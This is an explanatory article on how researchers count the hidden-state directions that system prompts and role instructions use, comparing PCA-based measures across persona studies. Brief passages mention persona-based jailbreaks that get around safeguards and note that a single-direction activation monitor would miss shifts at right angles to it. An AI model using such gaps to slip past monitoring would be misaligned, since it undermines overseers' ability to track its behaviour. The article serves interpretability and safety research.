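# How many directions system prompts and role instructions use when they shift a language model's hidden states

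## What does a system prompt change inside a model, and what is being counted?

A system prompt is text that a developer places before a user's message to tell a language model how to behave. It may set a tone, an output format, a subject area or a limit on what the model should help with. Many system prompts contain a role instruction, which tells the model to act as a particular kind of person or character. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, recommends setting a role and gives the example "You are a helpful coding assistant specializing in Python."

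A system prompt or role instruction changes what a model writes by changing the vectors, or long lists of numbers, that the model computes on the way to each word. Researchers have tried to count the independent directions in which these vectors move. The count would be one if every role instruction moved the vectors along the same line, even by different amounts, but it would rise with every new instruction if each moved them in an independent direction.

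### From text to hidden states

Most current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words). Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vector through a stack of layers, 80 in this case. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state, which many papers call an activation.

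Each layer adds to the vector it receives and passes the sum to the next layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any layer, it equals the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added. The vectors have hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. No single coordinate is special, because rotating the whole space, together with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, meaning fixed mixtures of many coordinates, instead of interpreting the coordinates one at a time.

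Tokens affect later tokens through attention, the part of each layer that carries information only from the hidden states of earlier tokens to those of later ones. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate the scale of this for Llama 3 70B in *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper about which parts of a language model might count as a mind. By the 101st token, each prediction draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens, and each link carries a signal of 128 numbers.

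Because of this one-way flow, a system prompt, which usually comes first, can alter the hidden states of everything after it. The user's question cannot alter the system prompt's hidden states. The system prompt enters the model as part of the same input as the user's messages. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, explains that a chat is a single sequence of tokens, in which special marker tokens usually show where one message ends and the next begins.

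### One question, with and without the pirate

The same page gives an example in which the system prompt specifies the style of a pirate and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The model, Zephyr-7B, begins its answer with "Matey, I'm afraid I must inform ye that humans cannot eat helicopters."

Suppose an experimenter runs the same question through a model twice, once with the instruction "You are a pirate" and once without it. (Some studies use a neutral prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant" for the second run.) In each run, the experimenter records the hidden state at the last token of the question, at a chosen layer. The activation shift is the hidden state with the instruction minus the hidden state without it. This shift is a vector. Its length gives the size of the change, and the counting concerns its direction.

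The shift measured on one question doesn't reliably show what a system prompt does in general, because an instruction to act as a pirate may affect a question about helicopters differently from a question about tax. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) therefore average over many requests. They pair a request such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus a demand for valid JSON, subtract the hidden states at the last input token, and average the differences. This tends to remove effects specific to one request and leave mostly the effect of the instruction. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a study of which system prompts bring back behaviour a model learned in fine-tuning, averages its similarity scores over questions for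 the same reason, because the hidden state reflects the question's topic as well as the prompt.

The experimenter also has to choose where to take the measurement. Once the model starts to answer, the two runs produce different words, so the tokens of one answer don't line up with the tokens of the other. Some studies therefore measure at the last token before the answer, and others average over all the tokens of the answer.

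### Variance and principal components

Suppose a hidden state had only two coordinates, so that each activation shift could be plotted as a dot on graph paper. Four prompts give dots at (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average to (0, 0). The variance along a line measures how widely the dots spread in that direction. It is the mean of their squared distances from the average, measured along that line. The variance is 2.5 along both the horizontal and vertical axes, so neither axis looks more important.

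If we turn the ruler by 45 degrees, the variance is 4 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling diagonal. The rising diagonal is the first principal component, the line along which the dots spread most. It accounts for 80 percent of the total variance of 5. The falling diagonal, at right angles to it, is the second component and accounts for the rest. If the two dots off the rising diagonal moved onto it, the whole spread would be one-dimensional, although describing each dot's position on the original axes would still take two coordinates.

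The same procedure works in 4,000 dimensions, though nobody can draw the cloud of dots. The first component is the line of greatest spread, the second is the line of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on until no spread is left. Counting directions then means counting how many of these lines are needed to account for most of the spread, and researchers have several formulas for turning that into a single number.

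### Three tables of vectors

Principal component analysis works on a table with one vector in each row. Studies of prompts use three different kinds of vectors as rows, and the resulting number of directions measures something different for each kind.

In the first kind of table, every row comes from the same prompt. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, put the hidden states of one query's input tokens in a table, then build a matching table for the same query under a system prompt. The difference between the two tables has one row per token, which is that token's activation shift. They ran 100 queries under 20 system prompts in each of 17 models. The number of directions in a difference table measures how much one prompt's effect varies across tokens, not whether different prompts, such as a pirate prompt and a lawyer prompt, act alike. If each row instead represents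 a whole query, still under one prompt, the number measures how much the prompt's effect depends on what the user asked.

A table of the second kind has one row per prompt or role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) chose 275 roles, such as *editor* and *ghost*, and wrote five system prompts for each with the help of another language model. They asked the model under study 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role, and a judge model removed those in which the role did not come through. They then averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of the remaining responses to get a role vector, which forms one row of the table. A role got two vectors, and so two rows, where they separated full from partial role-play. They also computed a default Assistant vector from answers to the same questions with no system prompt or with an instruction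 to behave normally. In Qwen 3 32B, one of their three models, the pirate was among the five roles whose vectors least resembled the default Assistant vector.

A role vector is an average hidden state, and subtracting the default Assistant vector from it gives a shift. Subtracting this same vector from every role vector moves all the points by the same amount, so the number of directions along which they vary doesn't change.

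Other choices do matter, even between tables that both have prompts as rows. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow fine-tuning, gave a Qwen3 model 1,000 persona descriptions and recorded a vector for each at the last token of the prompt, after each of 94 layers. Those rows hold the model's hidden states just before it starts to answer, while the rows of Lu and colleagues hold hidden states from answers given in character, averaged over hundreds of answers. That difference alone could make the two counts differ.

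The third kind of table has a row for each task that the model picks up from examples. If a prompt lists "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo", then gives "Peru", a capable model will continue with "Lima" without being told to name capitals. Stolfo and colleagues mention earlier work that extracted task vectors. A task vector is a hidden-state vector, taken from a prompt with worked examples, that makes the model perform the same task without those examples. The spread of a table of task vectors reflects differences between tasks, such as naming capitals and translating into French. There is no reason to expect these differences to span the same number of directions as those between roles such as pirate and lawyer.

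### Why one prompt can need one direction and a hundred prompts many

A made-up case shows how far apart the first two counts can lie. Let a hidden state have three coordinates, and let three prompts produce these activation shifts on three queries:

| Prompt | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate | (2, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Teacher | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
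| Lawyer | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 3) |

The shifts in the pirate row differ in length but all point in the same direction, so an analysis of that prompt alone finds one direction. The same is true of the teacher and the lawyer. The three averages in the last column point in three different directions, but principal component analysis finds only two, because it subtracts the common average and three points that form a triangle lie in a plane. With a hundred prompts built on the same pattern, in a space with at least a hundred coordinates, each prompt would still have a one-directional effect, but principal component analysis would find 99 directions in the averages.

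The opposite mismatch is also possible. Suppose the pirate prompt produces the shifts (1, 2, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, −2). These spread over two directions, but the second and third coordinates cancel in the average, which is (1, 0, 0). If the teacher's and the lawyer's shifts scatter in the same way around (2, 0, 0) and (3, 0, 0), the three averages fall on a single line. So we can't conclude anything about personas in general from finding that one prompt acts along a single direction, or assume that any one persona has a simple effect because there are few directions between personas.

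### What the number is good for

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's hidden states while it runs, to change its behaviour without changing its weights. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of the same vector can vary with the context, because later layers process it together with the rest of the hidden state.

Researchers can use steering to test whether a vector can replace a prompt. Stolfo and colleagues removed formatting instructions from the text and added the matching average shift instead. Across four models, this raised the share of answers that followed the missing instruction from around 10 percent to roughly 30 percent, compared with 60 to 90 percent when the instruction was written out and no steering was used. One vector per instruction therefore recovers part of the effect. The experiments used a separate vector for each of 12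 formatting instructions and 19 instructions to answer in a particular language. If all those vectors are mixtures of a few, developers could imitate a great many prompts by adjusting a handful of numbers.

The number of directions also matters for monitoring. Anthropic, describing the work of Lu and colleagues, reports that tracking a model's hidden states along a single direction can show when the model drifts out of its usual character. Limiting how far the hidden states could move along that direction cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that use a role to get around a model's safeguards, by roughly half. Such a monitor measures movement only along its chosen direction, so it would miss a shift at right angles to it. The more directions prompts use, the more the monitor would have to track.

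## How is the number of directions computed?

Researchers who count directions all use linear algebra to turn their table of vectors into a list of variances. They differ in whether they subtract the average vector before computing the variances and in how they reduce the list to one number, and either choice can double or halve the resulting count.

### From a table of vectors to a spectrum

The made-up pirate, teacher and lawyer prompts have average shifts of (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3). Stacked as rows, these shifts form a three-by-three table.

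The next step is centring, which means subtracting the average row from every row. The average here is (1, 1, 1), so the centred rows are (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2).

The next step is the singular value decomposition, which writes any table X as a product of three simpler ones, X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden states. Σ holds a non-negative singular value σₖ for each direction k, and U gives each row's position along each direction, up to scale. If the table is centred, the columns of V are the principal components, and the variance along component k is λₖ = σₖ²/n, where n is the number of rows. Some software divides by n − 1 instead, but this doesn't change the count, which depends only on the ratios between the variances.

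For the three prompts, the singular values and the variances are both 3, 3 and 0. This list is the spectrum. It contains a zero because n centred rows can spread over at most n − 1 directions. Lu and colleagues had between 377 and 463 role vectors per model, so they could have counted at most 462 directions for any model, even though each vector had thousands of coordinates.

They write that they "standardized" these vectors, but they only subtracted the average. In statistics, standardizing usually also includes dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. In the statistics tutorial *Effective Dimensionality*, Del Giudice (2020) recommends this rescaling for variables with incomparable units, such as age and income. The coordinates of a hidden state have no such separate meanings, and rescaling them would make the count depend on the choice of axes. For example, the four dots (2,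 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have equal variance along both axes, so rescaling leaves the variances along the two diagonals in the ratio 4 to 1. If we first turn the axes by 45 degrees, the same rescaling makes those two variances equal, and the dots seem to have two equally important directions.

### Turning the spectrum into one number

Each component's share, pₖ, is its variance divided by the total variance. Suppose a table of prompts has seven components with shares of 50, 20, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5 percent.

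The simplest measure counts how many components, starting with the largest, are needed for their shares to add up to a threshold. The 70% count, which Lu and colleagues report, is the smallest m for which p₁ + … + pₘ is at least 0.7. Here the first two components hold exactly 70%, so the count is 2. A 90% threshold gives 5.

The number of directions counted can depend heavily on the variance threshold when many components each hold a small share of the variance. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots all give similar answers to open-ended requests. The study used separate text-embedding models to turn metaphors written by 15 models into vectors. Depending on the topic and the embedding model, the first two components held 25 to 41 percent of the variance, but reaching 90 percent took 60 to 110 components.

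The participation ratio uses the whole spectrum and needs no threshold:

PR = (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ² = 1 / Σpₖ²

In the example, the squared shares are 0.25, 0.04, 0.01, and 0.0025 for each of the other four components. They add up to 0.31, so the participation ratio is 1/0.31, or about 3.2. The sum is the chance that two units of variance picked at random belong to the same component. With k equal components, that chance is 1/k, so the participation ratio is k.

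*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* computes this measure without the decomposition. It puts the inner product of every pair of centred vectors in a table, squares the sum of the diagonal entries, and divides by the sum of all the squared entries. For the pirate, teacher and lawyer, each diagonal entry is 6 and each of the other six entries is −3. That gives 18² / (3 × 36 + 6 × 9) = 324/162 = 2, which matches the two equal variances in the spectrum. With 1,000 personas, the table has 1,000 rows and columns, fewer than the 4,096 in the covariance matrix of the same hidden states.

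Papers use different names for this measure. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026), a study of where small transformers do their computing, calls it the participation ratio and traces it to physics and neuroscience. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) computes the same quantity for eight reasoning roles, such as planner and verifier, and calls it the "effective rank". The paper describes it as the participation ratio of the singular values, but its formula first squares them to get variances. Skipping the squaring would change the result for the seven shares from 3.2 to 5.6.

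Effective rank had an earlier meaning. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), wanted a version of a matrix's rank that could take values between whole numbers, for use in signal processing. They start from each singular value's share of the total, qₖ = σₖ / Σσⱼ, and take the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σqₖ ln qₖ)

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. It is 0 when one direction has the entire share and ln k when k directions have equal shares, so its exponential is 1 in the first case and k in the second. Roy and Vetterli prove that this exponential lies between 1 and the ordinary rank.

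Roy and Vetterli's formula uses singular values, not their squares. Taking square roots of the seven variance shares and rescaling them to add up to 100 gives about 30, 19, 13, 9.5, 9.5, 9.5 and 9.5 percent. The largest share falls from 50 percent to 30, and the effective rank is 6.3 out of a possible 7. Putting the variance shares into the same formula gives 4.5. Both versions fit the original definition because it applies to any matrix. The singular values of the table of vectors are the σₖ, and those of its covariance matrix are the variances λₖ. Del Giudice works from variances and cites Roy and Vetterli for the idea, so readers can't tell from a citation to their paper which version a study used.

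Usama and Chang apply the singular-value version to the changes that a system prompt makes across the tokens of a query. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) use the same version in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* to measure how much of the available space hidden states fill on ordinary text.

| Measure | Result for the seven shares | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| 70% count | 2 | Lu and colleagues |
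| 90% count | 5 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Participation ratio | 3.2 | *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Oskin, Herrmann and colleagues |
| Entropy rank on variances | 4.5 | Del Giudice |
| Entropy effective rank on singular values | 6.3 | Usama and Chang, Wang and colleagues |

### Why one spectrum gives five answers

The disagreement comes from the weight that each formula gives to small components. Del Giudice shows that the participation ratio and the entropy rank on variances belong to one family, which we can write as

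N(q) = (Σpₖ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The count equals the participation ratio at q = 2 and approaches the entropy rank as q approaches 1. As q grows without limit, the count approaches 1/p₁, where p₁ is the largest share. This limit is 2 in the example. The count falls as q rises because raising shares to a higher power shrinks the small ones most. Computing shares from singular values instead of their squares raises the count, because taking square roots brings small shares closer to large ones.

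The gap is modest with seven components but can be enormous in a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates. Suppose that one direction holds half the variance and the other 4,095 share the rest equally. The participation ratio is 4, the entropy rank on variances is 128, and the entropy effective rank on singular values is about 3,900. All three are correct, but a reader who saw only the last would not guess that one direction held half the variance.

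Published figures for the residual stream differ widely. Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of around 90 percent of the full dimension, using 10 million hidden states for each measurement. In a small transformer with 768 coordinates, Oskin found participation ratios of about 10 (roughly 1 percent) in the middle and 70 or more (roughly 9 percent or more) at the last layer. The models and texts differ, but using effective rank in one case and participation ratio in the other could alone produce a gap this large.

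A measure that responds to small variances suited Wang and colleagues, who were studying why methods that break hidden states into a large dictionary of features produce many features that never become active. Directions that the hidden states barely use were a likely cause. The same sensitivity makes the measure a poor choice for finding out whether one persona direction dominates. The first component's share of the variance, p₁, measures dominance directly. Del Giudice considers 1/p₁ too insensitive for general use as a count because it depends only on the largest component, but that is not a drawback when measuring dominance.

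A cumulative count is the most useful if the aim is to imitate prompts by steering along a few directions, because it fixes in advance how much of the variance the imitation may miss. The seven-share table has a participation ratio of 3.2, but steering along its first three directions would miss 20 percent of the variance. A cumulative count depends on its threshold, though, and Del Giudice describes cut-offs such as 80 or 90 percent as simple and often arbitrary rules of thumb. The count can also jump when the shares barely change. If the second share fell from 20 to 19.9 percent and the third rose from 10 to 10.1, the 70% count would go from 2 to 3, while the participation ratio would hardly change.

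Smooth measures are therefore better for comparing layers, or for comparing one model before and after training, as *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* does. Del Giudice recommends the entropy rank on variances as a general-purpose measure and the participation ratio as a more cautious, lower estimate. (Noise and the number of rows affect them all.)

Two very different spectra can give almost the same number. The participation ratio is 2 when two components hold 50 percent each, and almost exactly 2 when one component holds 70 percent and thirty others hold 1 percent each. The 70% count is 2 for the first spectrum and 1 for the second, and the entropy rank on variances is 2 for the first and 5.1 for the second. Schaeffer and colleagues met the same ambiguity when they applied the entropy formula to categories of metaphor. Among answers that offered a single metaphor for time,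 85 percent compared it to a river and no other comparison came close, yet the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, which might suggest two common ones.

These measures also don't depend on the overall size of the vectors. Multiplying every vector in a table by ten changes none of them, so a set of prompts that barely affects the model can have a higher count than a set that changes its answers substantially. In the metaphor study, answers about time had less total variance within each model than answers on any of the other 11 topics, but they ranked among the most varied on effective rank and participation ratio because their small variation was spread across many directions.

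The number of directions can be larger than the number of variables needed to locate the hidden states, depending on the shape they form. For example, hidden states arranged in a circle spread equally over two principal components, but an angle is enough to locate each one. Del Giudice calls the number of variables needed the intrinsic dimensionality, and the count taken from the spectrum the effective dimensionality. Research on prompts mostly concerns effective dimensionality, because steering and monitoring use straight directions.

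### What centring removes

The other choice is whether to subtract the average at all. Let sᵢ be the activation shift for prompt i, m the average shift over all n prompts, and dᵢ = sᵢ − m the deviation of prompt i from that average. The outer product of a vector with itself, written ssᵀ, is the square table of all products of its coordinates. Substituting m + dᵢ for sᵢ gives

sᵢsᵢᵀ = mmᵀ + mdᵢᵀ + dᵢmᵀ + dᵢdᵢᵀ

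When we average over the prompts, the two middle terms vanish because the deviations average to zero. The average of the last term is the covariance matrix C, so

(1/n) Σsᵢsᵢᵀ = C + mmᵀ

The left side is the uncentred second moment. An analysis without centring treats its eigenvalues (the amounts it assigns to its own perpendicular directions) as variances. The extra term mmᵀ acts only along the average shift, m, and its strength is the squared length of m. *On Relationships Between Uncentred and Column-Centred Principal Component Analysis* (2009) describes more generally how the eigenvalues and directions found with centring are related to those found without it.

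Suppose the deviations have variance 1 along each of four perpendicular directions, and the average shift is perpendicular to all four, with a squared length of 6. With centring, the spectrum is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the participation ratio is 4. Without centring, the same prompts and model give a spectrum of 6, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the average shift becomes a dominant direction with 60 percent of the total. The total is 10 and the squares add up to 40, so the participation ratio is 100/40 = 2.5.

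Skipping the centring can raise or lower the count. If the average shift had a squared length of 1, the uncentred spectrum would have five equal entries and a participation ratio of 5. The count for the pirate, teacher and lawyer likewise rises from 2 to 3 without centring. If the average shift had a squared length of 6 but lay along one of the four original directions, the spectrum would be 7, 1, 1, 1, and the participation ratio would drop to 1.9.

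The length of m also depends on the baseline. An uncentred count can therefore change when researchers measure shifts from a run with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" instead of one with no system prompt, while a centred count stays the same.

Herrmann and colleagues built each of their eight vectors by subtracting the average hidden state under a prompt that discouraged a trait from the average under a prompt that encouraged it. Their formula uses the singular values of the eight stacked vectors without first subtracting the vectors' average, and it gives participation ratios from 1.85 to 3.74 in four models. They acknowledge that using the same prompt template for every role may have lowered these figures. Such an effect could be large. In the model with the lowest ratio, the average cosine between two vectors, ignoring sign, was 0.55. Eight vectors of equal length with a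 cosine of 0.55 between every pair would have a participation ratio of 2.6 without centring and 7 with it. The real vectors are less regular, so centring might raise their ratio by much less, but the published numbers aren't enough to distinguish a small persona space from a large component that all eight vectors share.

Whether to centre depends on the question. A monitor that detects whether any role instruction is active could use a shift common to all roles, which centring would discard. The common shift does not help to tell a pirate from a lawyer. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* centres so that a fall in the participation ratio has to reflect a change in how the personas differ from one another. If fine-tuning moved every persona by the same amount towards a darker character, the centred ratio would not change.

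Centring over tokens removes the part of a shift that is the same for every token. Usama and Chang subtract the average over a query's tokens from each of their two tables, one with the system prompt and one without, before comparing them. If a prompt added the same vector to every token, the difference between the centred tables would be zero everywhere, and its effective rank would be undefined. Steering usually adds one fixed vector to every token, so their count leaves out the part of a prompt's effect that most resembles steering.

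The average shift from the default Assistant to a role is essentially the Assistant Axis with its sign reversed. An analysis that doesn't first subtract this average will therefore tend to find that axis whenever the average shift is large, even if the roles do not differ along it. Lu and colleagues subtracted the average from their role vectors, so any dominant component in their results must come from differences between the roles.

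## How many directions separate one prompted role from another?

Lu and colleagues compared hundreds of role vectors in each of three models and found that 70 percent of the variance lay along 4 directions in Gemma 2 27B, 8 in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. Most other counts from 2026, which used other roles and measures, fall between about 2 and 36. Some of this variation comes from the models, but much of it comes from which data the researchers analyzed and how they counted directions.

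### How 275 roles became 4, 8 and 19 directions

Lu and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to help create their list of roles, which mixes human types, such as *gamer* and *consultant*, with stranger beings, such as *oracle* and *hive*. Claude also wrote the system prompts, following examples like "Act as a programmer who comprehensively explains the complexities of different libraries." The researchers wanted questions that different characters would answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" They used the same questions for every role, so the questions' subject matter should largely cancel in the differences between role vectors.

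Another model, gpt-4.1-mini, graded each response from 0 to 3. A response got a 0 if the tested model refused, a 1 if it declined the role but offered to help anyway, a 2 if it still called itself an AI but showed some features of the role, and a 3 if it was fully in character. Responses graded 2 were used for the partial role-play vectors, and those graded 3 for the full role-play vectors. A role stayed in the study if either group contained at least ten responses. The hidden states came from the middle layer of each model.

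The 275 roles gave 448 vectors in Gemma, 463 in Qwen and 377 in Llama, so at least 173, 188 and 102 roles have two vectors. The two vectors for a role differ mainly in whether the model still presents itself as an AI. Each pair adds variance along this same difference, which may make the count of directions lower than it would be with one vector per role. Llama has the fewest vectors and the highest count, which fits this explanation. But Qwen has more vectors than Gemma and twice its count, so pairing can't fully explain the differences between the models.

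Noise, by contrast, raises the count, because it points in many directions and adds many small components to the spectrum. The random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of responses, so a vector based on ten responses carries about eleven times as much noise as one based on 1,200.

Even 19 is a small number for a table that could have spread over 376 directions. (Whether one of those directions dominates, and what it means, is a separate question.)

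The smaller components also differ more between models, so Llama's 19 directions are not simply Gemma's 4 plus 15 others. Lu and colleagues compared where the roles fall along each component in different models. For the first component, the correlation between any two models was above 0.92. For the second, it was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. For the third, it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's third component had almost nothing in common with theirs.

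Lu and colleagues reran the procedure with 240 character traits, such as *dramatic* and *acerbic*, in place of roles. Each trait had five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt instructing the model to show the trait and the other instructing it to avoid the trait. A judge scored the responses from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept traits for which at least ten pairs of responses differed by 50 points or more. They computed each trait's vector by subtracting the average hidden state without the trait from the average with it. It took 4 components to explain 70 percent of the variance in these vectors for Gemma and Qwen, and 7 for Llama.

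In Qwen and Llama, the trait counts are at most half the role count. One likely reason is that roles bring their own subject matter. A chef's answers will probably mention kitchens, and a ghost's will mention graves. But dramatic and undramatic answers to the same question share most of their content, which the subtraction removes. Gemma's count is 4 for both roles and traits, so subject matter may add few directions in some models.

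These few directions account for only part of the variation in hidden states during conversation. In 18,777 responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, Lu and colleagues found that the components of persona space accounted for between 19.4 and 33.6 percent of the variance in the three models. They suggest that the rest reflects the content and syntax of the responses. Single answers vary in far more ways than role vectors do, because a role vector can average more than a thousand answers, which removes nearly everything that makes one answer different from another. Hidden states still vary a good deal along the persona directions in ordinary conversation, so these directions aren't specific to role-play.

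### The prompt's effect and the effect of the answer

Averaging over the response makes a role vector harder to interpret, because the vector then combines the system prompt's effect on later tokens with the effect of the text the model writes. When a model plays a pirate and writes "matey", the hidden state at that word partly reflects the word itself, as it would if a user had pasted the same sentence into a conversation with no pirate instruction.

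Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has learned only to continue text, using in-character answers written by the instruction-tuned version, which has also learned to act as an assistant. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the corresponding components from the tuned version. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.) They conclude that the model probably acquired these directions before its assistant training. But both versions processed the same text, so the cosines would also be high if the role vectors mostly reflected the writing styles of roles such as pirate and consultant.

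Separating the effect of a role prompt from the effect of the text it produces requires giving every role the same text. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Granularity Axis* with 75 social roles, ranging from individuals, such as a worried parent, through organisations and institutions to world figures, such as the president of the World Bank. They first built role vectors from the model's own answers and found a direction along which the roles fell roughly in order of scale. They then gave Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each role prompt followed by an identical answer, taken from the model's default responses. The roles still fell in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.934 and 0.964. The role prompt therefore affects the hidden states of later words even when those words are the same for every role.

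The trace may be faint, however. Qin and colleagues also wrote matched role descriptions in eight subject areas, varying their scale, emotional tone and formality. At the end of the role prompt, scale explained 94 percent of the variation in Qwen that the other factors left unexplained, and 74 percent in Llama. These figures fell to 4 and 15 percent while the models read identical answers. The direction also changed in Qwen, where the scale direction measured at the end of the role prompt had a cosine of only 0.16 with the one measured over the model's own answers.

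Both results limit what the 4, 8 and 19 can mean. These numbers count the directions that distinguish models while they play different roles, including the effects of everything the roles lead them to write. The instructions alone could produce a different number of directions, and the directions themselves could differ. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* records hidden states before the answer begins, so it avoids mixing the two effects but doesn't capture the role-playing itself. Repeating principal component analysis with identical answers across roles would show how many directions the prompt sustains by itself.

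### Do other lists of roles and traits give similar counts?

Qin and colleagues' main experiment nearly replicates the count of directions that separate roles. They used Lu and colleagues' 240 questions and five prompts per role, and collected 90,000 responses from each of four models. Across the models, the participation ratio ranged from 3.39 to 8.56, and the first component's share of the variance ranged from 53 down to 31 percent.

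One of the four models, Qwen3-32B, also appears in Lu and colleagues' study, and both teams took hidden states from its middle layer. Qin and colleagues found a participation ratio of 4.42, with the first component holding 46 percent of the variance. These two figures set a minimum for the number of components needed to reach 70 percent. The squared shares of all components must add up to 1/4.42, or 0.226, and the first component supplies 0.212 of that. The remainder, about 0.015, is too small for four more components to hold the missing 24 percent while the rest hold the other 30 percent. At least six components are therefore needed, which is compatible with the eight that Lu and colleagues found using a much longer list of roles. The same calculation gives at least ten for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, compared with the 19 that Lu and colleagues found in the later Llama 3.3 70B.

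The agreement is encouraging because the two teams treated the responses differently. For this comparison, Qin and colleagues kept every response, including those in which the model may have played its role badly. But their list contains 15 roles at each of five levels of social scale, so scale was bound to account for much of the variance. The direction from small-scale to large-scale roles had a cosine of at least 0.96 with the first component in all four models. When they removed the scale direction from the two smaller models, the largest remaining component accounted for only 12 to 13 percent of the original variance.

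Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, show the same effect on a smaller scale. They gave Llama 3.2-3B eight deceptive personas, such as *spin doctor*, seven honest ones, such as *fact checker*, and a default assistant. The first component separated the deceptive personas from the honest ones. In a second set of personas, half flatterers and half critics, the first component separated the flatterers from the critics. A list of roles built around one contrast is therefore likely to give a prominent direction for that contrast, and probably fewer directions than a more varied list.

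Trait lists raise the same issue, but *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) took its list from outside AI research. The list came from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters on scales such as joyful–miserable. For each end of a scale, the researchers told Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct to be a character known for that quality, for example Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". They used five characters in ten situations, with three attempts at each combination, which gave 150 responses for each end. After a judge removed the unconvincing responses, they averaged the hidden states over the response tokens at layer 20 and subtracted one end from the other. This left 385 trait directions.

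The first component held 37 percent of the variance, the second 22 percent and the third less than 10 percent. The participation ratio was only 5.16 because the first two components supplied about 94 percent of the sum of squared shares. Reaching 90 percent of the variance still took 21 components, because much of the remainder was spread over many small ones. The first three held less than 69 percent, so reaching 70 percent took at least 4, which is in line with Lu and colleagues' trait counts of 4, 4 and 7.

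Centring made little difference here because the average of the 385 directions was only 6.8 percent as long as a typical direction. The average is short partly because the order of the two ends in each pair is arbitrary. Renaming joyful–miserable as miserable–joyful reverses its vector, so with a mix of orderings the vectors tend to cancel in the average.

Geng and colleagues have evidence that the directions beyond the first carry real information, not just noise. They compared the similarities between traits in the model with those in the volunteers' ratings and found a correlation of 0.76. When they removed the first component, the model's largest direction, from every trait direction, the correlation was still 0.61.

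Their work also shows that a count covers only the characters a model will play. When the prompt named a trait but no character, the model often refused to act out the trait's harmful end, and 18 of the 54 scales with such an end failed to produce the required ten usable responses. None failed when the prompt named both a character and the trait. Lu and colleagues' judge also discarded refusals, so their tables omit roles that a model consistently refused.

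The smallest published counts come from a set of roles that resemble one another. Herrmann and colleagues took their eight reasoning roles from a psychological theory that divides problem-solving into stages, such as reading, planning and checking. The participation ratio was 3.74 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 2.83 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 2.68 in Phi-4-reasoning and 1.85 in Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. Some roles overlapped much more than others, with an absolute cosine of about 0.75 between the solver and the verifier and about 0.18 between the interpreter and the planner. These figures come from only eight roles, without centring, so they are weak evidence of how many directions a wider range of characters would need.

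### A larger set and a curved space

At the other extreme, *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) used about 2,000 personas. About 1,500 were short descriptions, such as a pediatrician who avoids conflict, and 500 were literary characters. Three models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered 40 questions as each persona. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token of each answer, subtracted the hidden state produced with a neutral prompt, and averaged the differences over the questions.

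They needed between 200 and 500 principal components to retain 99 percent of the variance, a much stricter threshold than 70 percent.

For their main count, Xu and colleagues looked at each persona's nearest neighbours instead of the whole cloud. Doubling the distance from a point takes in about four times as many neighbours on a flat sheet and about eight times as many in a solid block, so the rate of growth gives the number of dimensions, even if the sheet is bent. One of their two methods uses these distances, and the other tests how many directions of local variation stand out from noise. The two agreed closely and gave between 15 and 23 dimensions.

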